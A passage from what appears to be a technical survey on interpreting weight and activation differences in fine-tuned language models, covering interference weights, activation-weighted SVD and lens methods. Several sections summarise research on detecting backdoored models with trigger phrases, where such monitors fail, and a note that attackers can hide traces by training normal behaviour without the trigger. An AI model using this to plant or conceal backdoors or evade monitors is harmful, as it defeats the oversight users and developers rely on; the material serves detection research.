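This is zero only if r_i is at right angles to r_a or d_j is at right angles to d_b. In superposition, few pairs of features are exactly at right angles.

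### Three features in two dimensions

Take three features at 120° to each other, with directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), in both the input and the output. The dot product of any two is −1/2. Strengthening the first feature's connection to itself by ε gives a weight difference with a single non-zero entry, ε in the top left corner. The virtual weights change as follows:

```
                  to 1     to 2     to 3

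from feature 1     ε       -ε/2     -ε/2
from feature 2    -ε/2      ε/4      ε/4
from feature 3    -ε/2      ε/4      ε/4
```

A reader who computed all the virtual weights would report nine changes, although training needed only one.

The three directions add up to zero, so every row and column of the table must also add up to zero, whatever ΔW is. Any update that changes one connection must therefore change at least four. Apart from its overall size, the pattern in the table is as close as two dimensions allow to changing only the first connection.

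The nine changes have very different effects. Suppose the layer started as a plain copy (W is the identity matrix) and a ReLU follows it. If only feature 1 is present, the readings for the three features before the change are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU sets the negative ones to zero. A small change raises the first reading to 1 + ε and makes the other two slightly more negative, so only the first differs after the ReLU. If only feature 2 is present, its reading rises by ε/4 and the other two stay below zero. So when features appear one at a time, six of the nine changes do nothing, two cause slight errors in features 2 and 3, and one is the change needed in training. When features 1 and 2 appear together, the six can affect the output. The reading for feature 1 then rises by only ε/2, because the negative change to the connection from feature 2 cancels half of the gain.

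Large networks have far more dimensions but also far more features. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features on each side, all in random directions, two directions on the same side typically have a dot product of about 1/64, positive or negative. Strengthening one connection by ε then changes the two million connections that share one of its ends by about ε/64 each, and the remaining trillion by about ε/4,096 each. The intended change makes up roughly 1/60,000 of the total squared change.

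These small changes also add up. If a fine-tune strengthens a million unrelated connections by ε, every other virtual weight typically changes by about ε/4. Among a trillion virtual weights, about 40 million would change by at least ε because of chance overlaps. A list of the largest changes would contain about forty accidental changes for every change the fine-tune required. These figures are rough because real features don't point in random directions.

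### A toy model with known answers

*A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) studies these accidental connections, called interference weights, in a network whose ideal connections are known. The network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter vector Wx and is trained to reproduce the list as ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Its virtual weights are the entries of U = WᵀW. The network has 100 features, each present 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. Copying needs only one connection per feature, from the feature to itself, so the other 9,900 of the 10,000 virtual weights should ideally be zero.

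They give two definitions of interference:

- The first compares each virtual weight with an ideal value, the one it would have if the network could learn its connections directly instead of through 20 dimensions. The gap between the two is interference.
- The second deletes one virtual weight at a time and measures the loss. If the loss rises, the weight is real. If the loss falls or stays the same, the weight is interference.

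The definitions can conflict. Suppose a weight should be 1 but is only 0.7. By the first definition it contains −0.3 of interference, but by the second the whole weight is real, because deleting it would hurt the network's performance.

Olah and colleagues then trained a second network from a different random seed and plotted its virtual weights against those of the first. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly, but the interference weights still did not match.

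In this first model, a reader could find most of the real weights by looking for large ones. This works less well in language models. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits) whose connections that made sense overlapped in size with those that didn't. To imitate this, Olah and colleagues replaced copying with a random sparse calculation on 128 features, squeezed through 16 dimensions. Real and interference weights then overlapped in size, so no threshold could separate them. The imitation is imperfect because the pattern didn't last when they trained the network to convergence. They describe the whole note as very preliminary.

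Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) reproduced the harder model in *Matryoshka Attribution*, but they had to fix the compressing matrix at its random starting values to get the same pattern reliably. They also used gradient descent to learn an importance score for each virtual weight, chosen so that the network worked as well as possible with only its top-scoring weights. These scores ranked the weights much better than size did. Keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all, as one would expect if some weights do harm.

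### Interference in a small language model

The best evidence from a trained language model comes from Turner, Wu and Batson's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026). Their transformer has one layer, a 256-dimensional residual stream, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and 2.9 million weights. They replaced the MLP's hidden units with 4,096 learned features, using a transcoder (a learned stand-in for the MLP), then multiplied out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output scores to get about 331 million virtual weights. For example, two matrices with about a million entries each multiply out to a table of 16.8 million entries on the direct path from the current token to the next one.

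The model can complete the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest virtual weight on the direct path from "IN" leads to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This connection can only make the predictions worse, and the model would gain nothing from learning it if each connection could be set separately. The features here are the input and output tokens, which are known in advance, so a badly chosen set of features can't explain the example.

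Turner and colleagues score each virtual weight in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. For a weight w that leads directly to an output token, it is

½ w² · average of s² p(1 − p)

where s is the activation of the source (1 or 0 for a token) and p is the probability the model gives to the output token. The result estimates how far the predictions would move if the weight were deleted, in nats, the unit of loss when logarithms are natural. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is deleted. It is positive for a weight that improves predictions and negative for a harmful one.

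A smaller weight can be much more effective than a larger one. Suppose two weights come from a token that makes up one in 1,000 tokens of text. The first weight is 3, and its output has a probability of one in a million whenever the token appears, so its effectiveness is ½ · 9 · 0.001 · 0.000001 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. The second weight is only 1, but its output has a probability of 20%, so its effectiveness is ½ · 1 · 0.001 · 0.16 = 8 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 18,000 times as large. If the second weight's output is also correct 20% of the time, deleting that weight would raise the loss by about 0.065 nats each time the token appears.

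The weight from "IN" to "utions" is like the first of these. It is about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN", because other paths in the model strongly suppress "utions". Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness instead of size puts "T" first and "E" second, both plausible continuations of an upper-case word.

A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. The largest weights of a feature for Chinese text lead to pieces of Chinese characters and are very helpful. But the largest weights of another feature, which responds to the ends of French words, lead to Arabic script and are useless or harmful. Across the model, both helpful and harmful weights appeared at every size. Effectiveness separates the two better, but only at the top of its range, where nearly all weights are helpful. In the middle, helpful and harmful weights are mixed.

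Large virtual weights can also cancel each other. One feature responds to line breaks in computer code, yet its largest positive inputs come from the token's position in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to nearly a constant. Anyone who looked only at the direct contribution would conclude that the feature tracks position.

Turner and colleagues then deleted the least effective virtual weights and measured the loss on new text, which was 3.38 nats to begin with:

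| Virtual weights deleted | Rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 0.01 nats |
| 85% | 0.07 nats |

A rise of 0.01 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 1% on average, so most of the connections hardly matter. However, 15% of 331 million is still 50 million, many more than the 2.9 million weights of the original model. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, about 48% had a positive average helpfulness, though for most of these it was very small. Keeping 90% of the total helpfulness in the sample would require about 2.4% of the weights, and keeping 99% would require 13.6%.

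Removing interference therefore didn't produce a model a person could read. Turner and colleagues suspect that the remedy is a better set of features that needs fewer connections, and that a better score for choosing which weights to delete wouldn't help much. The model is tiny, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so the percentages may be quite different in a large, fully trained one.

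### What carries over to weight differences

Both studies examine a network's weights, not the difference between two sets of weights. Much of what they found should also apply to the difference, because the formula for ΔU has the same form as the formula for U. The changes pass through the same narrow layers, so they overlap as the weights do, and a large change in a virtual weight need not be useful.

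The two scores carry over with a small adjustment. Instead of deleting a virtual weight from the fine-tuned model, one resets it to its value in the base model. For a connection that leads directly to an output token, this removes Δw in place of w, so the effectiveness of the change is

½ (Δw)² · average of s² p(1 − p)

with s and p taken from the fine-tuned model. The helpfulness of the change is the rise in loss when it is reset. Both depend on the text used for the average. A change may be helpful on the fine-tuning data and harmful on everything else, so it is worth computing the scores on both.

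Subtraction cancels interference that was already in the base model and didn't change, so a connection like the one from "IN" to "utions" disappears from the difference if fine-tuning leaves it alone. But labeling a connection as helpful or as interference in the base model doesn't tell us whether a change to it is useful. Training may usefully weaken a harmful interference weight, or it may alter a helpful connection only because that connection overlaps with another one.

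Training twins, two fine-tunes of the same base model, doesn't expose interference either. Both start with the same feature directions, so if both strengthen the same connection, the dot products in the formula are the same, and so are the accidental changes. A change that appears in both twins is unlikely to be gradient noise, but it can still be interference.

The difference is even harder to interpret when the two networks were trained separately. In the toy model of Olah and colleagues, the features are known and correspond exactly, so alignment isn't a problem. Once both networks are fully trained, their real weights agree but their interference weights differ, so subtracting one table of virtual weights from the other removes everything the networks learned and leaves only interference.

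Checkpoints from one long training run lie somewhere in between. The formula for ΔU assumes that feature directions stay fixed, which is a reasonable approximation for a short fine-tune. Over a long run the directions can move, which also changes the virtual weights.

Arora and colleagues provide some evidence from real weight differences. They fine-tuned language models on narrow tasks, such as answering French prompts in German. They learned an importance score for each hidden unit's share of the weight difference, choosing scores that kept the loss on the fine-tuning data low. Applying only the highest-scoring 0.1% of the difference to the base model recovered nearly all of the improvement on new examples of the task, but less of it on the training examples.

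A small part of the difference was enough for the task in this experiment, but that doesn't show that the other 99.9% is interference. The rest may hold further copies of the same learned change. The DARE results suggest this, since a random tenth of the entries was also enough. A hidden unit's share of the difference is also not the share of a single feature. The discarded part also affected behavior on other kinds of prompt. Side effects such as German answers to English questions usually came back only when a larger part of the difference was applied.

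### Whether interference can be ignored

A reader who wants to know what training taught the model would like to discard interference, since it doesn't help the model on its data. Olah and colleagues lean towards this view for research on AI alignment but aren't fully convinced. Interference weights are real connections in the network that people use, and they may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a network fail.

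To illustrate the suspected mechanism, suppose an output has interference weights of +0.01 or −0.01 from thousands of features. If a thousand features are active regardless of the sign of their weights, most of their effects cancel, and the output typically shifts by about 0.3. An attacker who activates a thousand features with positive weights shifts it by 10. Each connection is negligible on ordinary text, so a score based on ordinary text would discard all of them.

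The evidence for this mechanism is still limited. Elhage and colleagues report signs of a link in their toy models, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists adversarial vulnerability among the things that superposition was proposed to explain. An analyst studying weight differences can reasonably ignore interference when asking what a fine-tune was trained to do, but not when asking whether it introduced new ways to make the model fail.

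Overlap between features can also be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a network to compress and reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words occur in a Wikipedia passage. Words that tend to occur together received overlapping directions, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". The network reconstructed "Beatles" better from the whole passage than from the word alone in 81% of the test passages that contained it.

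By the second definition, such a connection isn't interference, because deleting it would raise the loss. So a reader can't just calculate how much each pair of features overlaps and subtract the result. If a fine-tune strengthens the response to "December" and the response to "Christmas" rises too, the second change might be an accident or part of what made the update useful, and the only way to find out is to measure its effect.

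### Whether mechanisms add up in the weights

A researcher might try to recover from ΔW a short list of the connections that training strengthened. The formula r_iᵀ ΔW d_j is a linear readout, and much better methods exist for activations. Shi and colleagues explain that a linear readout needs a number of dimensions that grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. With compressed sensing, which searches for the sparsest explanation of the data, the number of dimensions needed grows only about in proportion to the number of active features.

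Olah and colleagues consider doing the same for weights, which would require the weights to be a sum of separate contributions, one for each mechanism the network has learned. Parameter decomposition, which splits weights into simpler components, relies on the same assumption. Olah and colleagues now doubt this assumption and give a small counterexample.

Suppose two features share one dimension, the first stored as positive numbers and the second as negative numbers, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 is enough. If the mechanism for doubling each feature added its own 2, the weight would be 4, which would quadruple the features instead. Here the contributions combine more like a maximum than a sum.

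When two features share a weight, the ΔW from a fine-tune can depend on what the model learned earlier. Suppose the base model has a weight of 1, which copies both features. Fine-tuning it to double the first feature raises the weight to 2, so ΔW is 1, and the second feature is doubled as well. A further fine-tune to double the second feature has a ΔW of 0, because that feature is already doubled. The same fine-tune applied to the base model would have a ΔW of 1.

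ΔW is exactly the sum of the updates from all training tokens, but the effects of the mechanisms behind those updates may not add up, because each token's error signal depends on the weights at that moment. When two mechanisms share a weight and one has already set it correctly, examples of the other produce no error.

In this example, one could treat the shared weight as a single component that serves both features. This is harder when the features aren't exactly opposite, because then they only partly share some of their weights. Researchers don't know how common such sharing is in language models. If it is common, even a perfect list of features wouldn't let a reader divide ΔW into one part for each thing the model learned.

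### Training networks with few connections

One way around the problem is to train networks that have little superposition. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit could then connect to only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept over many units.

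Researchers searched sparse and ordinary models for the smallest part of each network that could still perform a simple task. In the sparse models, this part had about one-sixteenth as many connections as in ordinary models with the same overall loss. One sparse model uses just nine connections to close a quoted string with the right kind of quotation mark. If such a model were fine-tuned with its zero weights kept at zero, ΔW would have very few nonzero entries, each connecting units that are easier to name.

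Researchers also worked out how one model tracks nested brackets. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, which suggested that a long list would dilute the average and cause a mistake. The long list did cause a mistake, and it also fooled ordinary models of similar ability. Some adversarial inputs therefore exploit what a network has really learned, and removing every interference weight would not stop them.

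Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several units. Drori, whose replication Turner and colleagues cite, found that the small circuits extracted from sparse models don't always reflect how the model computes its answer. Gao and colleagues have begun to train sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned translations between their activations, but so far they have tried this only on four-layer models and simple tasks.

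## Reading the difference through activations

A weight difference ΔW has no effect until a layer multiplies it by an activation vector, so the size of the effect depends on both. Running the models on text shows which activations occur, but the results depend on the text chosen.

### Where a changed output comes from

Take a layer that computes z = Wx. Training changes its weights to W + ΔW, but it also changes the earlier layers, so the same text now reaches this layer as x + Δx. The output changes by

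Δz = ΔWx + WΔx + ΔWΔx

When a layer's weights W and input x both change, its output Wx changes by ΔWx + WΔx + ΔWΔx. The first term is the effect of the weight change on the old input, the second is the effect of the old weights on the change in input, and the third is the joint effect of both changes. *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (Yang, Simon and Bernstein, 2023) uses this identity to work out how large weight updates should be in wide networks.

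Suppose a single weight rises from 2 to 2.1 while its input rises from 3 to 3.5. The output goes from 6 to 7.35. The change in weight accounts for 0.1 · 3 = 0.3 of the 1.35 increase, the change in input for 2 · 0.5 = 1, and the product of the two changes for 0.05. About three quarters of the increase comes from earlier layers and doesn't appear in this layer's ΔW. Even a layer with unchanged weights can give different outputs, because its inputs may have changed.

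Researchers can measure the three parts by running both models on the same text and recording the input to each layer. The split is exact for any single matrix, but it doesn't extend neatly through the whole network because the nonlinear functions between matrices mix the parts.

Comparing activations shows how two models differ on a given text, but not which weights caused the difference. Halfway through a 32-layer model, for example, the difference between the two residual streams combines the changed outputs of 32 matrices that write to the stream, two in each of the first 16 layers. A weight difference is tied to a single matrix, but it doesn't show whether the change matters.

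### Weighting directions by how much the network uses them

The SVD ranks the directions of ΔW by their strength σ, but each direction adds σ(v·x)u to the output, so its effect also depends on v·x, the component of the activation x along the input pattern v. Suppose v·x averages 0.01 for a direction of strength 1, and 5 for a direction of strength 0.1. On average, the weaker direction changes the output 50 times as much as the stronger one, by 0.5 instead of 0.01.

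A matrix's largest singular value limits how much it can affect an activation. Yang and colleagues point out that this limit can be very loose when the activation lies only along the matrix's weaker directions.

A remedy is to weight ΔW by the activations before taking the SVD. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the tokens of some sample text. This matrix is called the second moment of the activations, and it records how large they are in each direction. The average squared length of the output change is then

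average of |ΔWx|² = trace(ΔW C ΔWᵀ) = ‖ΔW C^½‖²

where C^½ is the matrix whose square is C. An SVD of ΔW C^½ therefore ranks output directions by how much the new weights change the output on the sample text. For an output direction p, the row vector pᵀΔW gives the input pattern that produces it.

In the example, let the two directions lie along the coordinate axes and vary independently:

| | Direction A | Direction B |
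|---|---|---|
| Strength in ΔW | 1 | 0.1 |
| Typical activation | 0.01 | 5 |
| Strength after weighting | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Share of squared norm before weighting | 99% | 1% |
| Share of squared norm after weighting | 0.04% | 99.96% |

Weighting ΔW by activations also removes some of the arbitrariness that symmetries cause. If a hidden unit's activations are ten times smaller in both models and its output weights are ten times larger, the unit's column in ΔW grows tenfold and may dominate a plain SVD. But the output change ΔWx stays the same, and so does the weighted ranking of output directions.

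The drawback is that weighting by activations gives a low rank to behaviour that depends on rare inputs. Suppose a secret trigger phrase appears in one of every 100,000 tokens and produces an activation of 10 along direction A. On average, direction A accounts for only about 0.4% of the squared output change, even though the trigger changes the output by 10, twenty times as much as direction B normally does. If the sample text doesn't contain the trigger, direction A's share stays at 0.04%.

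Training builds ΔW from the activations of the training text, so that text tends to match ΔW's strong directions better than other text does. A strong direction that ordinary text rarely activates may be worth a closer look, because it may reflect training inputs missing from the sample of ordinary text. Adam and gradient noise make this inference less certain.

### Watching for unusual activations

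Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, build a monitor around this idea. They want to detect when a fine-tuned model is using something it learned in fine-tuning, without having the fine-tuning data. The method has four steps:

1. In each layer, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights for the two writing matrices.
2. Take the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
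3. Run the fine-tuned model on ordinary conversations. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with the residual stream at any token.
4. Flag a new input if any of its tokens falls outside one of these ranges by more than 0.01, then widen the range to include it.

The singular values are used only to select the directions. Each direction then has its own normal range of cosines, so a direction that is always active doesn't mask one that is usually inactive. For example, if ordinary conversations give cosines between −0.08 and 0.11 for some direction, a token with a cosine of 0.25 is flagged.

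The ranges also limit false alarms. If a new conversation is of the same kind as the n − 1 conversations before it, its highest cosine is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n, so it has a 1/n chance of setting a new maximum and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the probability of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. For 1,000 directions, 200,000 conversations are enough to guarantee a rate below 1%. In their main experiments, Zhong and Raghunathan got below 1% with about 50,000, probably because an odd conversation often falls outside several ranges at once.

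They tested the monitor on models with backdoors, which comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. They report that it flagged 93 to 100% of triggered outputs, with false positives below 1%. In their full results, however, it flagged only 67% for one LoRA fine-tune in which any of three words could act as the trigger.

Zhong and Raghunathan attribute the failure to the trigger words "2024" and "OpenAI", which were common in the ordinary conversations and had presumably widened the normal ranges. When they trained a replacement with rare trigger words, detection from the prompt alone rose from 27% to 53%, but detection by the end of the output rose only to 70%, so common words explain only part of the failure.

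The quality of the fine-tuning data also affected detection. With an earlier dataset that made the fully fine-tuned models write incoherently, average detection by the end of the output was between 56% and 99%, depending on the type of trigger. With cleaner data, it was between 93% and 100%.

A flag does not prove that the model has a working backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan also tested checkpoints saved during training. The backdoors matured at around step 250, but for single-word triggers the monitor already flagged every triggered prompt at step 100. It seems to respond partly to text that resembles the fine-tuning data, whether or not the behaviour has developed. Fine-tuning a control model on the same prompts with normal answers would show how much of the signal comes from the behaviour.

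Three other models had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove knowledge of a topic. For each of them, the ordinary conversations excluded the topic it was meant to forget. The monitor flagged 91% of outputs about Harry Potter in a model trained to forget the books, 95% of outputs about harmful content in another, and 36% of outputs about hazardous biology and cybersecurity in the third. False positives stayed below 2%.

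The method depends heavily on having the base model. Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the SVD directly to the fine-tuned weights of five models that had acquired backdoors through reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback:

| Model | Outputs flagged with the base model | Outputs flagged without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 7% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 100% | 45% |
| 4 | 100% | 43% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% |

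The false-positive rate without the base model was about 10%, so the 7% for the first model is no better than chance. The suspected cause is noise left over from the random starting weights, which subtracting the base model removes.

Measuring only how much the activations changed worked much worse. For the same five models, Zhong and Raghunathan ran each prompt through the base and the fine-tuned model and flagged it if the difference between their activations at a middle layer was unusually long. This caught 97% and 96% of triggered prompts in two models but only 12%, 52% and 20% in the other three. It also flagged 39 to 85% of harmful prompts that had no trigger. Safety training and the backdoor both change the activations, and one can tell these changes apart by their separate directions but not by the length of the difference.

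### Describing what each direction responds to

The same directions can help describe an unknown fine-tune. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each direction, they collected the conversations with the highest and lowest cosines and had GPT-5.1 summarise, in at most ten words, what those conversations had in common.

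The summaries mentioned emojis for 26 directions in Qwen, two in Llama and one in OLMo. These counts only partly matched how often the models used emojis in a separate test with 50 prompts where an emoji would be appropriate. Qwen used emojis in 50% of its replies and Llama in 6%, but OLMo used them in 26% despite having the fewest emoji directions.

Many directions had no clear subject. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations at one extreme were about Chinese politics, and the rest covered programming, Japanese grammar, a menu and the First World War. One would expect such mixtures if each direction of ΔW serves many features.

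The number of directions on a subject is also a poor estimate of how much training data covered it. OLMo's fine-tuning data is public, and 2 to 4% of it was about politics, yet no summary mentioned it. About 0.1% was prompts for the image generator Midjourney, and the summaries of three directions mentioned these. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that data on a subject doesn't always change behaviour. Maths made up 5 to 8% of the same data, but OLMo solved only 8.5% of the problems in a grade-school maths test.

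This approach can describe only behaviour that occurs in the conversations. If none of the million conversations contains a backdoor's trigger, the summaries will not mention the backdoor.

### The average shift on unrelated text

Comparing activations can reveal a narrow fine-tune even on unrelated text. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 passages of general text. For each of the first five tokens, they took the difference between the two models' residual streams at the middle layer, then averaged it over all passages to get one vector per position.

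Averaging cancels changes that vary from passage to passage. If fine-tuning moves the activations on one passage by +2 along some direction and those on another by −2, the mean is zero. Averaging leaves only the shift that fine-tuning applies regardless of the text.

Narrow fine-tuning favours a constant shift in activations. If every training document is about baking, the model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely in every context, and no training examples on other subjects correct this. The weight difference ΔW can easily produce such a shift because activations aren't centred on zero. If μ is a layer's average input, ΔW adds the constant vector ΔWμ to the layer's output, whatever the text is about.

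The shift is readable well beyond the first five tokens, but Minder and colleagues found that later positions generally carried less information. This may be because the opening tokens give the model little context, so its general expectations matter more.

Researchers read the activation-difference vectors by translating them into words and by steering, which means adding a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model generates text. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers. When researchers steered it with its own activation difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about "cozy cat coffee".

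To test the method, Minder and colleagues gave these readings to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to identify the fine-tune's purpose. The agent could also send up to five prompts to both models. A grading model with access to the correct answer scored the agent's description from 1 to 5. The test covered 33 fine-tunes of models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Most trained the model on either a set of false facts or harmful advice in one field.

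| Information given to the agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readings, no prompts | 82% | 24% |
| Activation readings, 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies, 50 prompts | 39% | 1% |

The readings clearly helped, but a grade of 2 usually required identifying only the broad subject. For the false-fact models, higher grades required specific details, such as the recommended oven temperature. The averaged shift is much better at revealing the subject of a fine-tune than its specific details.

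The trace is still strong enough to use when the difference also includes chat training. Minder and colleagues tested this on ten of the false-fact models by using the pretrained model from before chat training as the base, and the agent did about as well as in the earlier comparison.

### Whether the trace comes from overfitting

These successes may say more about artificial test models than about fine-tuning in general. A dataset with one subject encourages a constant shift, but a varied one doesn't. Minder and colleagues raise this objection themselves and test it with an intervention on the activations. Let δ be the average activation difference at one position, and let P = δδᵀ/|δ|² be the matrix that keeps only the part of a vector along δ. They replaced each activation h_ft of the fine-tuned model with

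P h_base + (I − P) h_ft

where I is the identity matrix. This restores the base model's value along δ and leaves everything else alone. If δ points along the first coordinate, h_ft is (3, 4) and h_base is (1, 5), the result is (1, 4).

If the shift is overfitting, removing it should raise the loss on the fine-tuning data and lower it on unrelated text. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. The loss on general text fell for the Qwen and Llama models but rose slightly for the Gemma model. Replacing activations along other directions also disturbed the Gemma model, so its result on general text is hard to interpret.

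In a second test, Minder and colleagues diluted the training data by mixing general text into a fixed set of 40,000 documents containing false facts. Adding just one general document for every ten of these weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agent's average grade never rose above 2.

The Llama model also learned the false facts less well when its data was diluted, which may explain part of the loss of its trace. Dilution weakened learning much less in the other two models, which suggests that a model can learn a planted fact without leaving a trace of it on unrelated text.

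The score of 91% is therefore unlikely to hold for ordinary post-training. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace of broad chat training, and a weaker but partly readable trace in models adapted to a wider field. Petrowitsch and colleagues compared weight and activation methods on the same backdoors and found that an attacker can also hide the trace by training the model to behave normally on prompts without the trigger.

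### Beyond the average

Averaging activation differences can hide changes that depend on the input. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) instead puts the activation differences for many tokens in the rows of a matrix, subtracts their mean and takes the SVD. If fine-tuning left a layer's inputs unchanged, an SVD of its output differences without subtracting the mean would give the same output directions as the weighted SVD of ΔW. When the inputs do change, the SVD also includes changes passed on from earlier layers.

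Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on logical inference, maths, refusals and tool use. The activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.96 at each of the three layers measured. Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by 28% of their length. At layer 7, a single direction accounted for 68 to 89% of the variation in the differences. At layer 22, no single direction accounted for more than 17 to 33%, perhaps because changes from many earlier layers had accumulated.

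The concentration at layer 7 may be partly an artefact, because a few tokens in language models have enormous activations, and a small change to these tokens could dominate an SVD. Zhong and Raghunathan left most tokens out because of these enormous activations when they measured the length of activation differences.

A few directions can still contain most of the information that matters for a task. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) describes an experiment with a base model that answered 36.3% of a task's questions correctly. Replacing its layer 18 activations with the fine-tuned model's, only along the 16 directions where the two differed most, raised its performance to 91 to 94% of the fine-tuned model's. But the fine-tuned model had to process each question first, so the replacement values may reflect its partly worked-out answers as well as a general change in how it works.

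### Choosing between weights and activations

Activation methods need inputs that make the change visible in the activations. In a case study, Zhong and Raghunathan looked for the main directions of variation in one backdoored model's activations. These directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample included 313 triggered prompts, but not when it included only ten. Someone who doesn't know the trigger would probably have fewer than ten.

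A weight difference contains the change even when no one has suitable inputs to reveal it. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) examines weight differences in fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, without running any images through the model. For a version fine-tuned to recognise flowers, the strongest directions in the weight difference matched concepts such as "alpine flowers". A language model judged most of the strongest directions relevant to the fine-tuning subject, although such a check is easier to pass when the judge is told the subject.

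The weights don't show how important each direction is. In Zhong and Raghunathan's case study, a direction from the fourth layer's attention difference cleanly separated triggered prompts from others, but it ranked only twelfth in its matrix by singular value, so there was no reason to pick it over the eleven above it based on singular values alone.

It therefore makes sense to take candidate directions from the weights and use activations to see when the network uses them. For a fine-tune with one narrow subject, the average activation shift is a quick first check, since it requires only five tokens from each passage. For a possible backdoor, the plain SVD is a better starting point than the weighted one, which favours the directions the network uses most on ordinary text.

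Subtracting activations, like subtracting weights, makes sense only if the two models share coordinates. When two checkpoints are far apart in a training run, part of the activation difference may come from features that changed direction without changing their role. Comparing separately trained networks requires a method that avoids subtraction, such as a crosscoder, which learns one set of features for both networks.

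## Translating the difference into words

Researchers can describe an unlabeled direction from ΔW by the texts that activate it, but only if they have the right texts. A language model's unembedding matrix, W_U, offers another way. In its last step, the model multiplies the final residual stream by W_U to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and it is most likely to write the tokens with the highest scores. Multiplying a direction from the weights by the same matrix gives a ranked list of tokens without running the model on any text.

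### The logit lens

The logit lens applies this last step to a vector from the middle of the network. For an activation h_ℓ at layer ℓ it computes

logit lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so a ranking doesn't need it.

The writer nostalgebraist introduced the method in 2020 to read activations, and Petrowitsch and colleagues trace how others later used it to read weights. In 2022, Geva and colleagues found that the output vectors of MLP layers promote recognisable concepts when projected onto the vocabulary. Millidge and Black projected the singular vectors of whole weight matrices that year, and Dar and colleagues extended the approach to many other parameters in 2023. Katz and colleagues applied it to gradients, and this is how they read "team" from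 the update in the Messi example.

The logit lens skips every layer between ℓ and the output. This matters little near the end of the network, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so a direction written there reaches the output mostly unchanged. If an earlier layer writes the direction, dozens of later layers can still read it and write something else in response. A middle layer may also represent "whale" along a different direction from the one the output layer uses.

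Suppose the stream has two dimensions, and the output layer scores "whale" by the first coordinate and "piano" by the second. A middle layer writes the direction (0, 1), which the logit lens decodes as "piano". The later layers then add three times the second coordinate to the first and halve the second. The direction reaches the output as (3, 0.5), so "whale" scores higher than "piano".

According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, Belrose and colleagues found in 2023 that the logit lens favours some tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced, uses a separate map for each layer, trained to reproduce the model's final output. But a map trained this way tends to skip to the answer on prompts where the model passes through an unspoken intermediate step.

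### The J-lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which estimates what the later layers do to a direction. A small nudge to the stream at layer ℓ and token position t shifts the final stream at that position and, through attention, at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives that relates the nudge to the shift. The lens uses its average,

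J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

taken over positions t, over positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand varied texts. One matrix multiplication then stands in for all the later layers:

J-lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this is the logit lens. In the two-dimensional example, J_ℓ has rows (1, 3) and (0, 0.5), so it turns (0, 1) into (3, 0.5).

The Jacobian computed on a single text mixes a direction's general tendency to produce a word with how the direction is used in that text. Averaging over many texts keeps the general tendency, which suits a weight difference well because a direction from ΔW isn't tied to a particular text.

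The lens also assigns each word a direction of its own at every layer. Let u_w be the row of W_U for word w, written as a column, and Γ the diagonal matrix of the final normalisation's gains. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, write the word's direction as

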